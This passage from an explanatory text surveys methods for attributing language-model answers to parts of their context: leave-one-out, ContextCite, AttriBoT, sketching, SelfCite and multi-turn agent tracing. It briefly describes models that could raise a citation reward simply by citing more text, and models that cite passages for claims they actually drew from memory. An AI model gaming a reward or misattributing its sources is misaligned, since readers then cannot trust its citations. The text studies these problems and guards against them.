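They also ran a version in which the model reuses the attention weights from the original text, so that only the content of the masked words changes. Several gradient methods then consistently beat attention on Soft-NS, which suggests that some words receive attention without contributing much content, as in an attention sink.

Attention did better in a test that deleted whole words and counted changed decisions. It ranked first on Mistral, and on the smaller Llama only Value Zeroing and one version of Grad-ELLM beat it. These high rankings came from the film reviews, since gradient methods were ahead on BoolQ for both models. The 2019 finding that gradients locate decisive evidence faster than attention therefore does not hold generally for these transformers, although the earlier test erased attention weights instead of words.

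The correction equalises how much text each method keeps, but does not make the masked text familiar to the model. Huang and Chan's formula randomly keeps or zeroes each word's whole embedding, so every masked text has words removed completely, which soft removal was meant to avoid. On film-review sentences with the smaller Llama, most methods beat random scores on Soft-NS only when about 50% to 65% of the words remained. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need more context, or that the methods may put the top words in the wrong order. The model may also respond so erratically when most words are zeroed that no choice of words to keep would help.

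## Removing context to find what a language model's answer relied on

Language models often answer questions using documents in their prompts, such as a user's files or articles found by a search tool. Context attribution scores parts of the prompt, called sources and usually sentences, paragraphs or whole documents, by how much they influenced the response. The tester removes some sources and measures how much less probable the original response becomes.

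A source can cause a statement or support it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call the search for causes contributive attribution and the search for support corroborative attribution. The two can come apart:

| | The source supports the statement | The source does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The source caused the statement** | The model reads a date and repeats it | The model misreads a date and gives a wrong one |
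| **The source did not cause the statement** | The model already knew the date from training | The source is irrelevant |

In one test, the language model Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an encyclopedia article about a town in New York. The sentence with the highest attribution score was about a protester who had set himself on fire. That sentence probably caused the refusal, although it does not support one. Removal tests are meant to find what caused an answer, but many people who read citations want evidence that supports it.

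### The leave-one-out score

Let $C$ be the set of sources, $Q$ the question and $R$ the response. The leave-one-out score of source $s_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

The tester feeds the model the shortened prompt followed by the original response, rather than generating a new one, and records the probability the model gives to each token of that response. If removing a source lowers the probability of the whole response from 0.6 to 0.06, the score is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. To score a single statement, the tester uses only the probabilities of that statement's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the response in place.

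Scoring $n$ sources takes $n + 1$ runs of the model. The Wikipedia articles in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' datasets had 166 sentences on average, and the longest had 872.

### ContextCite

ContextCite needs fewer runs because it removes many sources at once:

1. Make 32 or more copies of the prompt, deleting each source from each copy with probability ½.
2. For each copy, calculate the probability $p$ of the original response and convert it to log-odds, $y = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
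3. Fit a linear model that predicts $y$ from which sources are present.
4. Use the weights of the linear model as the scores.

If $v_j$ is a list with a 1 for each source present in copy $j$ and a 0 for each one missing, the third step finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - b - w^\top v_j\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The last term is the LASSO penalty, which sets small weights to zero. The method is close to LIME but weights every copy equally.

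In one example with 98 sentences, 32 copies were enough. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 results, but LASSO can if most of the true weights are zero. The number of copies it needs grows roughly as $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sources and $k$ is the number that matter. In this example, two sentences accounted for the response, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

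Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate scores in two ways. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is comprehensiveness computed with log-probabilities when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) resembles faithfulness correlation but uses rank correlation. Sources are removed at random, and the LDS is the rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the actual probabilities of the response.

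ContextCite with 32 runs of the model matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and semantic similarity on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. Attention came close to ContextCite with a Llama model but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. Both tests delete sentences just as ContextCite does, so they may favor it over attention and gradients, as any test may favor a method that uses the same procedure.

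### Two sources that state the same fact

Documents from a search often repeat each other, which makes redundancy a more serious problem here than in most deletion curves. Suppose sources A and B both state the fact that the question asks for:

| Sources in the prompt | Probability of the response | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0 |
| Only B | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Only A | 0.88 | 0.02 |
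| Neither | 0.10 | 2.20 |

Leave-one-out gives sources A and B a score of 0.02 each, although the response depends almost entirely on having one of them. If a third source affects only the wording and removing it lowers the score by 0.05, leave-one-out ranks that source first.

ContextCite does much better because half of its copies without A also lack B, and removing A makes a large difference when B is missing. Ignoring the LASSO penalty, A and B each get a score of 2.20. These scores correctly predict that removing both lowers the log-odds by 4.39, but they also predict a fall of 2.20 for removing only one, when the actual fall is 0.20. The LDS does not reveal this error, because both methods rank the probabilities of the four combinations in the table correctly and so get a perfect score.

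ContextCite also fails when more sources repeat the fact. If any one of five sources is enough, a given source matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one random subset in 16. Its score falls to about 0.27. With ten such sources, the score would be 0.009, small enough for the penalty to set it to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few random removals to check the model's predictions, and the example shows that this check should compare the predictions' sizes as well as their ranks.

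### Faster leave-one-out scores

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out:

- **Reuse earlier work.** A language model processes text from left to right, so removing a late sentence does not change the computation for the sentences before it. Storing that computation saves about half the arithmetic, and made the calculation 1.6 times as fast in practice.
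- **Remove paragraphs first.** The tester scores whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones and then scores the sentences within them.
- **Use a smaller model.** A small model from the same family calculates the probability of the large model's response. The tester can accept its scores or use them to choose which sources the large model should score.

With 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, keeping two paragraphs takes 10 runs on nearly full prompts and 20 on prompts a fifth as long, or about an eighth of the computation needed to score every sentence. On a dataset of questions that draw on several documents, the drop from removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Scores from models with one billion and eight billion parameters correlated at 0.88 and 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

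Together the shortcuts made scoring the sources more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. Liu and colleagues also report a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than ContextCite. But they measured accuracy by how well each method found the sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores. ContextCite estimates a different quantity, and in the example with A and B, this measure would lower its accuracy for correctly ranking them high. The paragraph shortcut could make matters worse, because if A and B are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph changes little, so the first stage may discard both.

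AttriBoT offers no guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove one under an assumption about the model. They give each source a dial $w_i$ that runs from 0, fully present, to 1, fully removed, and turn it by gradually reducing the attention that the source's tokens receive. If $\phi(w)$ is the log-probability of the response and $e_i$ turns only dial $i$ to 1, then

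$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i}(0) + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2}(0) + \dots$$

One backward pass through the model gives the first derivatives for all sources. Computing every second derivative would take too much compute, so the method estimates the ones it needs from random directions. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $g$ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the $i$-th entry of $Hg$ multiplied by $g_i$ equals $H_{ii}$ on average. The method estimates the higher-order terms in a similar way. It then actually removes from the context the few sources whose estimates look least certain.

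All the leave-one-out values come out within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with high probability, after

$$O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

model calls, however long the prompt. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to the same kinds of query can do better by more than a constant factor. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the expression is about 215, times an unstated constant, so the saving appears only when a prompt has at least hundreds of sources. Each call also costs more than an ordinary run, because it computes several orders of derivative.

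The assumption, called stability, is that the terms of the expansion shrink fast enough regardless of prompt length. Liaw and colleagues checked it on one prompt of 12 short passages with a one-billion-parameter Llama. The terms shrank over the four orders they measured, but they note that removing each passage in turn might have been faster at that size. The proof is an advance in reducing the computation leave-one-out requires, but it doesn't help with A and B, whose exact scores are already 0.02.

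### Training models to cite what matters

Many systems have the language model write its own citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal to train such a model without human labels. If $E$ is the set of sentences the model cites for a statement $r$, the reward is

$$\underbrace{\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{necessity}} + \underbrace{\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)}_{\text{sufficiency}} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

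This is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, as in Zhou and Shah's search, but with log-probabilities in place of probabilities. In the example with two duplicates, the reward is 0 for citing only A, 2.20 for citing both and −2.20 for citing an irrelevant source. The reward therefore favours citing both duplicates, although a reader needs only one of them to check the claim.

Citing more text is also an easy way to raise the reward, so Chuang and colleagues reject candidate citations longer than 384 tokens unless they come from a single sentence. When fine-tuning the model on pairs of worse and better citations, they pad the shorter citation in each pair with random nearby sentences so that the model cannot learn simply to cite more.

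An eight-billion-parameter model already trained to cite started with a citation F1 of 73.8. This score, out of 100, combines how fully and how precisely the cited text supports each statement. Using the reward to choose the best of ten candidate citations raised it to 77.5, fine-tuning raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. ContextCite, applied to an ordinary Llama of the same size, scored 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256.

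The reward measures how removing context changes the model's output, while GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences support the answer. The improvement is good evidence that removal effects help to locate supporting text, but it does not show that the model used the sentences it cites.

### How the out-of-distribution objection changes

A document with one sentence missing is usually still ordinary text. Language models train on documents that vary widely in length and quality, so the premise that masked inputs are unlike the training data is much less plausible for text than for photographs with grey patches.

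Deleting a sentence can still change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage that says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, then that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. A single deletion breaks few such links, but ContextCite deletes about half the sentences at a time. Methods that reduce attention to passages instead of deleting them, like the dials of Liaw and colleagues, also run the model on partly suppressed passages that don't correspond to any written text.

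Keeping the response fixed also makes the test strange. Without the relevant document, a model might normally reply that the documents do not say, but the test still measures the probability of the old answer, even if the model would now almost never give it. Because the score uses log probabilities, a fall from 0.001 to 0.00001 adds as much to it as a fall from 0.9 to 0.009.

The larger difficulty is that deleting a document does not delete what the model learned in training. Just as a generator that fills a gap in a photograph can restore the evidence the tester removed, the tested model can supply a missing fact from memory, which acts as a second copy of the source that the tester cannot remove. If B in the table were a memory rather than a document, A would still score 0.02, even if the model had read the answer from A. That score correctly measures the effect of removing A, but it does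 not show that the model ignored A.

### Telling memory from context

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether attribution scores can show where a claim came from. To label claims by source, they changed a fact instead of deleting it. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and a model that repeated the original number had used its memory. They discarded cases where the answer contained neither number.

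Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The larger models cited a passage for at least about 90% of these claims, roughly as often as for claims taken from the passages. The share of claims from memory depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years.

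The table shows how well several signals separated the two kinds of claim. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory looks more like memory than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, so 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, largest effect of any passage | 0.541 to 0.667 |
| Removing all the passages, measured over the sentence | 0.619 to 0.751 |
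| Removing all the passages, measured at the disputed number | 0.697 to 0.877 |
| ContextCite with 64 runs, on one model | 0.507 |
| Whether any passage supports the claim, according to a separate model | 0.452 to 0.553 |

The interval for ContextCite runs from 0.413 to 0.605, so the result is compatible with chance, and also with ContextCite being better than leave-one-out, which scored 0.541 on the same model. Only 35 of that model's 426 labelled claims came from memory, too few to tell which method is better.

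Abbas and colleagues attribute the weak results to the fact that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, whereas changing a number makes the passage and the model's memory support different answers. When another passage or the model's memory can supply the same number, deletion causes only a small drop, whichever source the model used.

Even the best signal tested mostly detects whether the model already knew the number. The Qwen model could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims. It answered from memory on 13.2% of these, compared with 2.9% of the 205 claims where it could not. On the other 191 of the 220, it followed the edited passage despite knowing the original number. When only the 220 claims were counted, the best signal's AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.651.

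The labels are also limited because they record what a model does when the passage and its memory disagree. In ordinary use the two usually agree, and either may be enough to produce the answer. There may then be no single correct answer to which one the model used, just as there is none for A and B.

### When the model learns the documents

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, created the memory they wanted to study by fine-tuning three language models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Each test question came with six passages, three from that collection and three from texts the models had not seen. They compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, before and after the fine-tuning.

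The rankings changed considerably, scoring between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure of agreement that gives most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 for identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure, because a passage contains the same knowledge whether or not the model has already learned it. Requiring stable rankings is sensible for someone checking an answer. But fine-tuning can change how much an answer depends on a passage, and a faithful attribution should then change too. The low agreement therefore shows that the scores are poor measures of how well a passage supports an answer, but it doesn't show that they misidentify what caused the answer.

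They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had learned in training. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No other threshold for turning scores into labels did noticeably better on the two models they checked, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the low accuracy. A passage can get a low score because the model already knows its content or because the passage is irrelevant, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

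The usual tests do not expose this problem, because they also remove text. Trinh and colleagues point out that the drop from removing the top source favours leave-one-out methods, while the LDS favours ContextCite. Their results only partly fit this. AttriBoT had the larger drop with Qwen models on all three main datasets, but ContextCite had the larger drop with a Llama model, by 64.2 to 38.9 on one dataset. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on this measure, so AttriBoT's approximations may have missed important sources with the Llama model.

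Memory is also a reason to be cautious about AttriBoT's small stand-in models. Among the Qwen models that Abbas and colleagues tested, the share of claims that came from memory rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. A small model may need a document that the large model could do without, and would then score that document too highly.

### Conversations with many turns

When a model acts as an agent, calling tools and reporting results over many turns, it writes much of its own context. This creates a problem for removal tests, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues noticed in a two-sentence response. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, it can calculate the age from its own first sentence, so removing the document that gave the birth year barely affects the second statement.

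*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent based this claim on an earlier message in which it judged the customer eligible, and it based that judgement on the customer's stated health reason and an insurance record. A single pass of attribution instead pointed to the confirmation that the booking had been cancelled, which doesn't mention insurance.

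The Tokengeist method repeats the attribution. It finds the turns that a claim depends on, then the turns that those depend on, until it reaches something the user or the system wrote. When it reaches a tool's result, it moves to the message that called the tool. On one set of agent conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average for two attention-based methods. With ContextCite on a Qwen model and a second set of conversations, the share rose from about 41% to about 85%.

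ContextCite's weak single-pass result is more likely due to the indirect route through the model's own messages than to a shortage of runs. Tang and colleagues attribute it to the shortage, since they used 64 runs and the conversations had a median of 77 sources. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ContextCite had handled 98 sentences with 32 runs when only two mattered. Averaged attention, which uses no removals, found even fewer of the original sources in a single pass, about 35%. Repeating the attribution also multiplies the computation, since each step with ContextCite takes another 64 runs. On the longer conversations, this took 70 seconds per claim on average.

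Language models produced this benchmark's correct answers by tracing where each piece of information entered the conversation, and people checked samples and settled some disagreements. The answers record a plausible history of the information, which is closer to what supports a claim than to what caused the model to write it. In the longer conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages, but the attributions came from smaller open models. The high scores there show that Tokengeist can reconstruct where a claim's content came from, without establishing which turns GPT-4.1 depended on when it wrote the claim.
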